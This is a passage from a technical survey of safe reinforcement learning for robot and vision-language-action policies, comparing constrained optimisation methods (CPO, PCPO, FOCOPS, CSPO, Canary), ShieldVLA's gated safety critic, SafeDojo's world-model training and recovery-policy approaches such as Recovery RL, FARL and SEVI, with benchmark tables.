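A second step of the same size would bring the cost to 2. These predictions are approximate, so CPO finishes each update with a line search that shortens the step until the constraints hold on the recorded data.

### A guarantee that permits an excess of 140

Substituting the old state frequencies for the new ones causes an error, and Achiam and colleagues prove how large it can get. The error is at most

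$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\bar D_{\text{TV}}$$

where $\bar D_{\text{TV}}$ is the average share of probability that the update moves from some actions to others, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. A standard inequality limits $\bar D_{\text{TV}}$ to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside the trust region. A policy that solves the update problem therefore satisfies

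$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.141\times0.99\times0.1}{0.0001}\approx 140$$

If the cost per step is at most 1, the robot's total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, even if it violates a constraint at every step. The guaranteed bound is higher than 100, so it does not rule out any policy.

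The excess is large because the denominator contributes two factors of 100. One arises because costs add up over about 100 steps, and the other because slightly different actions at each step can carry the robot further from the states it used to visit. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 reduces the excess to 1.3, but then a collision 50 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.005. A smaller trust region also helps in principle, but bringing the excess down to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005, and an update could then raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.5005.

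The bound also assumes an exact solution and exact advantages, but CPO approximates both. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues train a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and add that probability to the constraint cost.

### Small excesses in practice

In practice, updates do much less harm than the bound allows. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but imposed a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. In another task, robots had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. Policies trained with a multiplier updated in the usual way generally met the limit eventually, but not throughout training. On the circle task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about update 350, and then its cost spiked because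 the multiplier was too low for the new behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

Training the same four-legged robot with a fixed penalty was sensitive to the penalty's size. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

CPO looks less impressive in a later comparison. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, trained twelve algorithms on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five training runs per task. In four of the tasks, a robot had to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous areas. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the cost:

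| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Point robot, buttons | 7.0 / 25.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Car, goals | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Car, buttons | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |

CPO ended above the limit on three of the four tasks, by up to a third, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on two. On two running tasks, CPO stayed well below the limit, with costs of 19.6 and 18.3. Neither result comes near the theoretical excess of 140, but solving the small constrained problem evidently doesn't keep costs closer to the limit than a well-tuned multiplier does.

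### A matrix too large to store

The matrix $H$ has one row and one column for every weight in the network. Achiam and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which have a few thousand weights, so $H$ had millions of entries. For a VLA policy with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 49 billion billion entries.

CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to find $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ without forming the matrix $H$. The method repeatedly multiplies $H$ by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. A single update may need dozens of these before the line search begins, while PPO would spend that time on ordinary gradient steps. Stopping early saves time but makes the step less accurate. Fine-tuning only small adapter layers would make the problem considerably smaller, though every multiplication would still pass through the whole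 network. Tayal and Nambi know of no published version of CPO for VLA policies and did not build one for their comparison.

Several algorithms keep part of CPO's approach and simplify the rest. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. In the two-weight example with a cost of 1.5, the first step is $(0.08, 0.06)$ and the second reduces it to $(0.05, 0.06)$. The reward rises by 0.38, compared with 0.46 for CPO, which uses the whole trust region.

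At a cost of 4, PCPO needs no separate recovery rule because it moves directly to $(-0.20, 0.06)$. That point is more than twice as far away as the trust region allows, so the linear predictions are less reliable. The worst-case bound of Yang and colleagues is the same as CPO's when the current policy meets the limit, and grows with the excess when the policy exceeds it. Across four tasks, they measured about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward than with earlier methods. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, PCPO did slightly worse than CPO on the first task in the table, with a reward of 19.8 at a cost of 27.1. PCPO also still needs the matrix calculations.

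FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, proposed, avoids them. If a policy could assign any probability to any action, the best solution to CPO's problem would be

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how far the new policy moves. In the kitchen, the straight path had a reward advantage of $+0.05$ and a cost advantage of $+0.1$, and the detour had the opposite values. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the probability of going straight falls from 0.50 to 0.45. FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradient steps to bring the network close to these target probabilities.

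Computing the correct $\lambda$ and $\tau$ is impractical in large problems, so FOCOPS fixes $\tau$ in advance and raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to how far the policy is measured to be above or below the safety limit. CPO was designed to avoid this kind of running multiplier. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, FOCOPS earned 43% more reward than CSPO on one running task while meeting the limit, but it exceeded the limit by almost a quarter on both goal-reaching tasks.

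CSPO keeps the running multiplier and adds a temporary correction to it whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction grows with the excess and shrinks with the square of the cost gradient, because a large correction would overshoot where small changes in the weights have a large effect on cost. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, and on the four in the table it had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. It requires only one extra gradient per round, which makes it a more realistic candidate than CPO for a large VLA policy. However, Belouadah and colleagues warn that the gradient estimate can become noisy when costs are sparse, as they are when a robot rarely breaks anything.

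### Limiting the chance of a very costly episode

All these algorithms still limit only the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapt CPO to limit how often an episode's cumulative cost $C$ exceeds a chosen level $\ell$:

$$\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$$

The obvious way to enforce this is to charge a cost of 1 for every episode above $\ell$ and run ordinary CPO. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, though, only about 20 of 1,000 episodes then carry any information about cost. Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a high cost given only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. For $\mu<\ell$,

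$$\Pr(C\ge\ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right)\sigma^2\ \le\ (\ell-\mu)^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean cost has to lie at least seven standard deviations below $\ell$, whereas about two would be enough for a normal distribution.

This caution can rule out acceptable policies. In the mug example, path A always has a cost of 3, while path B has a cost of 20 in 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise. If the cost may exceed 10 in at most 5% of attempts, both paths qualify. But path B has a mean cost of 1 and a variance of 19, so the inequality only guarantees that the probability of exceeding 10 is at most $19/(19+81) = 19\%$, and the algorithm rejects path B.

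The variance is not a sum of costs at each time step. The algorithm, Canary, therefore includes the running total of past costs in the state and assigns each time step the resulting increase in the squared total. If each violation has a cost of 1, the fourth in an episode raises the squared total from 9 to 16, so Canary assigns it 7. These increases add up to the final squared total, so a critic can learn to predict its expected value in the usual way. If no update within the trust region can satisfy the new constraint, Canary reduces the mean cost first, and reduces the spread only once the mean is close to $\ell$.

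Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ on a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a point robot avoiding hazards, and a small grid world with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO limits the mean cost of the worst episodes, and CPO here uses the simple charge for each episode above $\ell$. Each method had 30 training runs per task:

| Task | Method | Episodes above the cost level | Runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
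|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Hazards | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Icy grid | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest costly episodes on every task, but also the lowest reward of these three methods. Tangri and Calliess call it the only method that reliably satisfied the limit on every task, although CVaR-CPO was just as reliable on the hazard task. On the battery and hazard tasks, Canary did not satisfy its own stricter constraint in any run. It still met the 2% limit there because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative.

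This approach works best when most episodes have some cost, as with battery use, because every episode then helps to estimate the mean and variance. If only 1% of a robot's attempts involve a violation, 1,000 attempts contain about 10 with useful information, and Canary loses its advantage. Its worst-case bound also has CPO's factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it is similarly loose.

### Reward in safe situations, safety in dangerous ones

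Another way to avoid a multiplier is to pursue reward and safety at different times. *CRPO* (2020) devotes each whole update to one of them, reducing cost if the measured cost is above the threshold and increasing reward otherwise. It responds immediately when cost exceeds the threshold, but a robot that behaves badly only near glass then also stops learning about reward in the empty parts of the kitchen.

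ShieldVLA makes this decision separately for each situation. Its reachability critic $Q_m$ estimates the worst safety margin ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can after its next action. For each camera observation $o$, the algorithm computes the policy's average action $\bar a_\theta(o)$ and checks whether its value exceeds a small threshold $h$. The result is a gate $\zeta(o)$, which is 1 if the value is above $h$ and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

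$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\zeta(o)\,L_{\text{reward}}(\theta;o)\;-\;\beta\,\big(1-\zeta(o)\big)\,Q_m\big(o,\bar a_\theta(o)\big)\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual PPO loss for reward alone.

While the robot is lifting the mug with plenty of space around it, the gate is open and the policy learns from reward only. A slightly higher chance of a later collision makes no difference as long as a safe continuation exists, whereas PPO-Lagrangian would already penalize the action for it. When the arm swings towards the wine glass and the critic's value falls below $h$, the gate closes. Progress towards the sink then no longer affects the update, which changes the average action in whichever direction raises the critic's value, for example by lifting the hand or slowing it down.

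The coefficient $\beta$ determines how strong this push is, and its update rule is nearly the same as the one for a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(\beta_t+\eta\,(\bar c_t-c_{\max}),\ 0.5,\ 15\big)$$

Here $\bar c_t$ is the average cost per episode and $c_{\max}$ is its limit. ShieldVLA therefore still has an adjustable penalty multiplier, but applies it only in situations that the critic rates as unsafe. But the same network weights produce the robot's actions in every situation, so a large update that steers the robot away from the glass may also change how it moves in other situations.

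### Results in five simulated environments

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, an earlier method that learns from images where a robot can stay safe. Success again means completing the task without a violation. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average cumulative cost:

| Environment | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA | ShieldVLA's budget |
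|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.18 / 1.31 | **0.32 / 1.30** | 3.0 |
| Wheeled robot, drive to a ball | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | **0.54 / 6.90** | 3.0 |
| Household robot, navigate | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.24 / **1.22** | **0.68** / 1.44 | 2.32 |
| Household robot, fetch | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.18 / 6.34 | **0.49 / 5.50** | 8.67 |
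| Robot arm, reach past a cylinder | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.8 | **0.45 / 3.50** | 2.0 |

ShieldVLA had the highest success rate of these methods in all five environments, on average 13 percentage points above SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi state that it reduced cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but their table does not support this figure. The reductions in the five environments are 51%, 53%, 21%, 39% and 74%, an average of 47%, and total cost fell by 55%, from 41.5 to 18.6. They also report zero cost for the simulated car in the text but 1.30 in the table.

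The improvement over SafeVLA is smallest on the two household tasks, which come from SafeVLA's own benchmark. In household navigation, VisionCBF had a lower cost than ShieldVLA but succeeded only about a third as often. The cost gap is also about the size of the variation between ShieldVLA's training runs. The larger reductions are in environments where Tayal and Nambi had to set up SafeVLA themselves, and different SafeVLA settings might have narrowed the gap.

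ShieldVLA's cost also exceeded its own budget by 75% for the robot arm and was more than twice the budget for the wheeled robot. Part of the wheeled robot's excess may come from longer episodes, since the test allowed 400 steps per episode and training allowed 100.

All five environments are simulations, and the car's policy is a small network that Tayal and Nambi do not count as a full VLA model. They did not test on a physical robot, which would require recalibrating the safety labels and readjusting the gate threshold.

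### How much the gate contributes

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in both its critic and its policy update, so the main results cannot determine which of the two matters. To separate them, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and its labels for the wheeled robot but replaced the gate with a penalty:

$$L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max\big(0,\,-Q_m(o,\bar a_\theta(o))\big)\Big]$$

| Method | Success | Cost |
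|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic with a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| ShieldVLA's critic with the gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

They attribute the improvement to the gate, not to the critic alone. This is convincing for success, where the difference of 21 percentage points is about four times the variation between training runs. The table suggests the opposite for cost, since the version with a penalty achieved nearly nine tenths of the reduction relative to SafeVLA.

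The penalty is zero wherever the critic's value is positive, so, like the gate, it applies only in states that look unsafe, although Tayal and Nambi describe it as acting in every state. The main difference is that with the penalty, the robot keeps learning from reward in those states. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that ignoring reward when the robot was in danger helped on the one task tested. A comparison with an ordinary cost penalty that uses the same labels would test the broader claim that gating is better than a multiplier.

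### When the critic is wrong

If the critic wrongly classifies a movement as unsafe, the robot gets no reward signal for it. Suppose the critic classifies every movement within 5 cm of the wine glass as unsafe, and the mug stands 3 cm from the glass. The robot will learn to back away from the mug but never to pick it up. A low measured cost does not solve this problem, because it can reduce $\beta$ no further than 0.5, and the gate stays closed at any value of $\beta$. A Lagrange multiplier can fall to zero, and the policy would then learn from reward again. On both household tasks, ShieldVLA's cost ended well below its budget, and the algorithm cannot use the remaining budget to increase success.

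Such errors can also persist. A robot that avoids the mug collects no new experience of safe movements near it, so the critic has little data for correcting its estimates.

If the critic misses a danger, the gate stays open and the policy learns from reward alone. That may make the dangerous movement more likely, because the straight path past the glass is also the fastest. In ShieldVLA, recorded costs affect only $\beta$, so collisions can raise it, but that has no effect where the gate is open. PPO-Lagrangian is partly protected because its cost advantages include the costs recorded after each action, so a collision counts against the movements before it even if the safety critic did not predict one.

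The critic can still learn from the collisions if its labels include them. But those labels come from a vision-language model, and Tetteh and Fleming found that another image model's scores did not rise before contact.

Where the gate is closed, training also pushes the policy toward actions whose safety the critic overestimates. For the robot arm, Tayal and Nambi trained two critics and used the lower estimate in the training target, which makes such overestimates less likely.

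The threshold $h$ sets the balance between false alarms and missed dangers. For the simulated car, raising it from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08. The success rate peaked at 0.46 with a threshold of 0.05, where the cost was 0.82. It fell to 0.37 at the default threshold of 0.20, though the main results list 0.32 for the same setting. With the threshold at 0.05, the policy did better on both measures than a version trained on true distances, which had a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13. Choosing the threshold may therefore matter as much as having accurate labels. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the threshold has to be tuned by hand when unsafe events are very rare, because the robot then gathers too little experience near the boundary to show where it lies.

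After training, ShieldVLA runs the policy without the critic. This makes the robot faster and simpler to operate, but nothing in ShieldVLA will block a dangerous movement if the policy outputs one.

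## Getting unsafe experience without damaging the robot

A safety critic learns to predict accidents from examples of accidents, which a policy produces in large numbers as it learns by trial and error. *SafeDojo* reports 4,282 unsafe attempts while training a single policy with SafeVLA's method on simulated tabletop tasks. On a real arm, many of these would have damaged an object or at least required someone to reset the scene. *Physical AI* calls large-scale random exploration on physical robots generally impractical because attempts are slow, resets are costly, parts wear out and some movements are dangerous. The unsafe experience can instead come from a simulator or a learned world model, or from practice on the real robot with a recovery policy ready to take over.

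### Restarting just before the fall

Simulated accidents waste only computing time, so SafeVLA could train for 15 million steps or more. A simulator can also return repeatedly to the moment before an accident. *SAC-Loco* (2025), which trains four-legged robots to withstand disturbances, uses this ability to label data for its critic. Whenever the robot fails, the algorithm stores the preceding 150 steps. It later restarts the simulation from each stored state, lets a recovery policy take over and records whether the robot recovered. The critic learns to predict from a given state whether the robot will recover.

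If an arm is swinging towards a wine glass, recovery might succeed from 20 steps before the impact but fail from 5. Labelling every step with the original episode's outcome would mark both moments unsafe. Restarting the simulation from different steps shows when the arm could last have stopped in time. A real robot can't run this test because it can't return to the middle of a swing.

However, the labels are only as accurate as the simulated physics. If the simulator models the glass as a solid block that slides when the arm nudges it, the critic will learn to predict little harm from nudging a glass.

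### Practising in predicted video

SafeDojo fine-tunes OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA policy with 7 billion parameters, inside a world model with 14 billion. The world model started out as the video generator Wan 2.2 and then learned to predict what the camera will show after given robot actions. A round of training works like this:

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and proposes a chunk of eight actions.
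2. A small network, the safety head, estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps. Its inputs are the proposed actions and the world model's internal representation of the scene before the chunk.
3. The world model generates eight video frames, one per action. An image classifier scores how likely it is that each frame shows the completed task.
4. The policy continues from the predicted frames, usually for up to 240 steps.
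5. After 16 such attempts from the same start, GRPO compares them and updates the policy.

An attempt's reward is its average success score over all steps, so finishing sooner gives a higher reward. The cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities. As in Constrained GRPO, the algorithm normalises reward and cost separately before combining them. The cost threshold is 0.2, and the multiplier's step size is 0.05.

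Small errors can add up because each chunk starts from frames the world model generated. By step 240, the video has gone through 30 rounds of prediction. SafeDojo occasionally froze the input frames when training the world model to make it more tolerant of poor inputs, but still lists accumulated error as a limitation.

### A limit on the riskiest steps

This cost differs from the one in a CMDP, which adds up over the whole episode. With a perfectly accurate safety head, an attempt that touches an obstacle for 16 steps has a cost of 1, and so does an attempt that pushes against it for 200 steps. An attempt with three steps of contact has a cost of $3/16 \approx 0.19$, which is below the threshold even though the robot has hit something.

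Averaging only the riskiest steps keeps a short collision in a long episode from almost vanishing, as it would in an average over all 240 steps. But the threshold of 0.2 no longer corresponds to a number of collisions, or to any quantity that a safety engineer could easily defend. At the checkpoint that SafeDojo's developers selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. In the main test of what appears to be the same task, the policy hit an obstacle in 28% of episodes. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the substitute limit does not establish that the policy will meet the original CMDP constraint when it is used.

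SafeDojo reduces the number of accidents needed for training but still requires some. For each group of four tasks, it uses 1,500 trajectories recorded in an ordinary simulator, half with collisions and half without. The world model and the safety head both learned what an accident is like from the 750 trajectories with collisions, and policy training added no more collisions.

On held-out recordings, the safety head had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, far better than the image scorers that gave no useful warning in other experiments. However, the threshold of 0.2 depends on accurate probabilities, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

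### More tasks completed, about as many collisions

SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to the tabletop tasks of LIBERO. Its Level I, which SafeDojo trained on, places them close to the object the robot has to pick up. The comparison includes WMPO, which also trains in a world model but has no safety cost. These are averages over 16 tasks:

| Method | Task success | Safe success | Episodes without a collision | Steps in contact per episode |
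|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.00% | 63.9% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.00% | 71.3% | 16.1 |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.88% | 64.4% | 15.4 |
| SafeDojo | **64.5%** | **53.25%** | **72.8%** | **10.6** |

The imitation policy learned only from collision-free demonstrations but still hit something in more than a third of episodes. SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. The published percentages imply 50 episodes per task, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points for the difference, not counting variation between training runs.

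Nearly all of this lead comes from completing more tasks. SafeDojo and SafeVLA avoided collisions in almost the same share of episodes, and 83% of each method's successes were collision-free. However, SafeDojo's policies spent a third less time in contact with obstacles. The effect of the safety cost is clearer in the comparison with WMPO, which avoided collisions about as rarely as imitation learning alone.

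SafeDojo and WMPO also trained a separate policy for each task. The SafeVLA policy with 4,282 unsafe attempts apparently covered four tasks, which may explain some of the difference in task success.

The ablations cover one task, moving a bowl to a plate, with the multiplier starting at 0.3. The full method had a safe success rate of 48%. Removing the safety head lowered it to 38%, and replacing the constrained update with an unconstrained one lowered it to 34%. With a fixed multiplier, task success rose from 60% to 68%, but safe success fell slightly, to 46%. Without the success scorer, the policy succeeded in only 3% of episodes, so training it only to avoid collisions taught it almost nothing about the task.

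Starting the multiplier at 0.2 instead of 0.3 raised safe success from 48% to 58%, as large a change as removing the safety head made. Starting it at 0.6 reduced safe success to 26%. The starting value matters because training has only 20 to 100 updates, and each can lower the multiplier by at most 0.01. An adaptive multiplier is supposed to make this kind of tuning unnecessary. The ten-point differences could be due to chance, however, even with 100 episodes per version.

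### Five tasks with a box in the way

SafeDojo's developers then used real Franka arms, with a box placed in the robot's path. They added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real accidents. Each method had ten attempts at each task. WoVR is another world-model method without a safety cost. The numbers are successes without touching the box:

| Task | Imitation only | SafeVLA | WoVR | SafeDojo |
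|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 2 | 5 | 4 | **9** |
| Pick out an apple | 2 | 6 | 4 | **9** |
| Put bread in a toaster | 1 | 3 | 2 | **7** |
| Stack two blocks | 0 | 3 | 1 | **5** |
| Stack two blocks with two arms | 0 | 1 | 0 | **5** |
| Total out of 50 | 5 | 18 | 11 | **35** |

This difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts. WoVR completed 33 tasks but touched the box in 22 of them, so training in a world model does not by itself teach a robot to avoid collisions. SafeDojo completed 38 and touched the box in 3. SafeVLA completed 20 and touched it in 2, a slightly higher rate. The result is the best evidence so far that a VLA policy can learn to avoid real collisions from simulated ones. But a box on a table is easy to recognise and simulate, and touching it breaks nothing.

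### Handing over control

If the robot does have to practise in the real world, something must stop it before an accident. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the work between two policies. A task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. A critic estimates the probability of failure after each action it proposes, and if this exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, a recovery policy acts instead:

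$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{fail}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low estimated risk. When the arm is about to swing past the wine glass, the recovery policy might lift the hand and move it back. The task policy resumes as soon as the actions it proposes look safe again.

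In such moments, the task policy proposes a swing, but the robot retreats instead. If the algorithm trains the task policy on the retreat, the policy learns nothing about what happens when it proposes the swing, and may keep proposing it indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the result under the proposed action, so the policy learns that swinging at the glass moves the hand backwards and earns no reward. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

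The critic and the recovery policy need examples of failure before practice begins. To collect these for most tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In one task, a surgical robot had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles, using only camera images. They collected 6,000 steps this way, 649 of them with violations. On this task, Recovery RL then had about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In simulation, it had between 2 and 20 times as many.

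The component that failed differed between tasks. In a simulated task of pulling out a block without toppling others, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95% of violations, so it had taken over too late or acted badly. On the surgical robot, it was not active in any violation because the critic had missed the danger, so even a perfect recovery policy would not have helped.

### FARL: a short look ahead

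*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to policies already trained on demonstrations. Its method, FARL, replaces the critic with a small world model that predicts violations over the next few steps under the task policy. If their discounted sum exceeds a limit, a recovery policy takes over.

In four simulated pushing and ball-kicking tasks, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than the same fine-tuning method without protection. Using Recovery RL's critic instead led to 92% more failures in the ball task, where the robot has to anticipate where the ball will roll, and 14% to 32% more in the others. During a million steps of practice with FARL, between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still ended in failures that would have needed human help.

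Li and colleagues also fine-tuned policies with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and both earned far lower rewards. They suggest that such algorithms are incompatible with policies learned from demonstrations. SafeVLA is a counterexample because it uses PPO-Lagrangian on such a policy, so the settings may partly explain the low rewards.

FARL was tested on a real Franka arm in three tasks: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving flower, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task demonstrating the task itself, ways of failing and ways of recovering. During 50 practice episodes, FARL reduced the number of time steps spent in failure by 73.1% on average, which may partly reflect shorter failures rather than fewer of them.

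Li and colleagues report a performance gain of 11.3% for FARL, measured against its own starting point. The unprotected policies improved by about 15% but started lower. FARL still finished ahead on two of the three tasks, and the robot evidently could learn while the recovery policy was restricting it.

A theorem in *Failure-Aware RL* shows how replacing risky actions might also speed up learning. It assumes that safe actions have a higher reward advantage than risky ones. That is plausible if a failure ends the attempt, but not if, for example, the robot's fastest path to the sink goes past a wine glass and the reward has no penalty for breaking it.

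### SEVI: stepping in when the critic does not know

In SEVI, Shithil and Liu use their evidential critic to trigger a recovery policy whenever the estimated risk or its uncertainty exceeds a limit. They set both limits in advance, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. The recovery policy learns from demonstrations of a person steering the robot out of trouble, including 200 for the real task.

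That task was to insert a USB connector without touching forbidden parts of a circuit board or pressing too hard. Each method practised in three sessions of three hours:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery, ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery, SEVI's critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery, SEVI's critic, risk and uncertainty | **15** | **83%** |

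All three versions with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the improvement in the last row comes from better decisions about when to use it. Taking uncertainty into account halved the number of unsafe events. It helped less in simulation, reducing them by 34% when the robot had to pull a block from a stack and by 14% when it had to fit a nut onto a peg.

Shithil and Liu also tested whether the uncertainty estimate reflects a lack of data. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failures from one spot on the circuit board where the robot tended to get stuck. The more failures a critic was trained on, the lower its uncertainty was on new attempts at the same spot.

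SEVI also had the highest success rate despite its frequent interruptions, perhaps because the robot lost less practice time to accidents. But it still had 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that it will prevent them all. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted failure only as a penalty during training. The robot still carries out the risky movement and relies on separate hardware safeguards.

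Frequent switching to a safe controller can disturb learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), abrupt switches made the critic's training error grow until learning became unstable. The proposed explanation is that the data jump between two very different behaviors.

None of these experiments with recovery policies used a VLA policy. The networks were small, and FARL's real robot got object positions from a separate vision system.

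### When recovery works too well

A good recovery policy prevents the failures that the critic should learn from. Suppose the critic estimates that a swing past a wine glass has a 40% risk of failure, and the limit is 30%. The recovery policy takes over every time, so the robot never completes the swing and the critic gets no new evidence about it. Meanwhile, the data fill up with similar situations that ended well. If the critic keeps training on them, its estimate for the swing may drift below 30%. The recovery policy would then stop intervening, and the robot could hit the glass.

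*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described a similar cycle, in which policies learned to avoid catastrophes, forgot about them and then repeated them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), after an agent had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action at critical moments kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. In another test, a human blocked every catastrophe at first. Once the blocking stopped, the agent kept causing a few, despite large penalties.

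The simplest remedy is to stop training the critic. Li and colleagues freeze both the world model and the recovery policy during practice because new failures are scarce. Experiments with Recovery RL suggest that this does little harm, since the results got much worse without the initial failure data but suffered much less without later updates. But a frozen critic becomes outdated as the policy changes. When Srinivasan and colleagues kept training their critic while a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk faster, the robot earned considerably more reward than with a frozen critic, which had overestimated the new policy's risk of failure.

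Another option is to keep old failures in the training data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a separate memory and uses them to correct cost estimates that are too low. Even a small amount of data can help. Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 hand-labelled steps to the data for a simulated car and significantly reduced its failures during training.

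The policy that produces the failures also matters. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a critic trained on data from an exploratory policy worked better than one trained on data from the recovery policy. A likely reason is that a policy trained to avoid accidents has too few of them for the critic to learn where danger begins.

### What each method can miss

A simulator can generate millions of accidents, but only the kinds its designers modelled. A policy may train for years of simulated time without encountering a glass that shatters or a cable that catches on the gripper.

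World models are limited by the recordings they are trained on. If all recorded collisions involve sturdy objects, the predicted video may show a wine glass standing undisturbed after the arm has passed through it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that smaller data sets were skewed towards safe situations and made failure detection less accurate. Their filter remained reliable when it also treated unfamiliar predictions as failures. SafeDojo's safety head has no such measure of uncertainty, so it could assign a low probability to a collision unlike those in its data and give no warning.

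Practice on a real robot involves the right physics but yields very little data. People can stage a slip or a bump for the critic, but they will not stage a burned hand, and a three-hour session is unlikely to include an accident that happens once in a thousand hours. SEVI's uncertainty estimate helps only if the dangerous situation produces unusual camera or sensor data. A hot pan that looks just like a cold one could pass both of SEVI's tests.

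## Ambiguous and conflicting instructions

A robot that has learned to avoid every hazard in its training can still do harm because of what someone asks it to do. Instructions cause trouble in four ways, each of which calls for a different response:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Pop the mug in the basin" | Do the same as for "put the mug in the sink" |
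| Ambiguous | "Move the cup", with two cups on the desk | Ask, or act in a way that is safe for either cup |
| Impossible or contradictory | "Put the mug in the sink and leave it on the worktop" | Stop and explain the problem |
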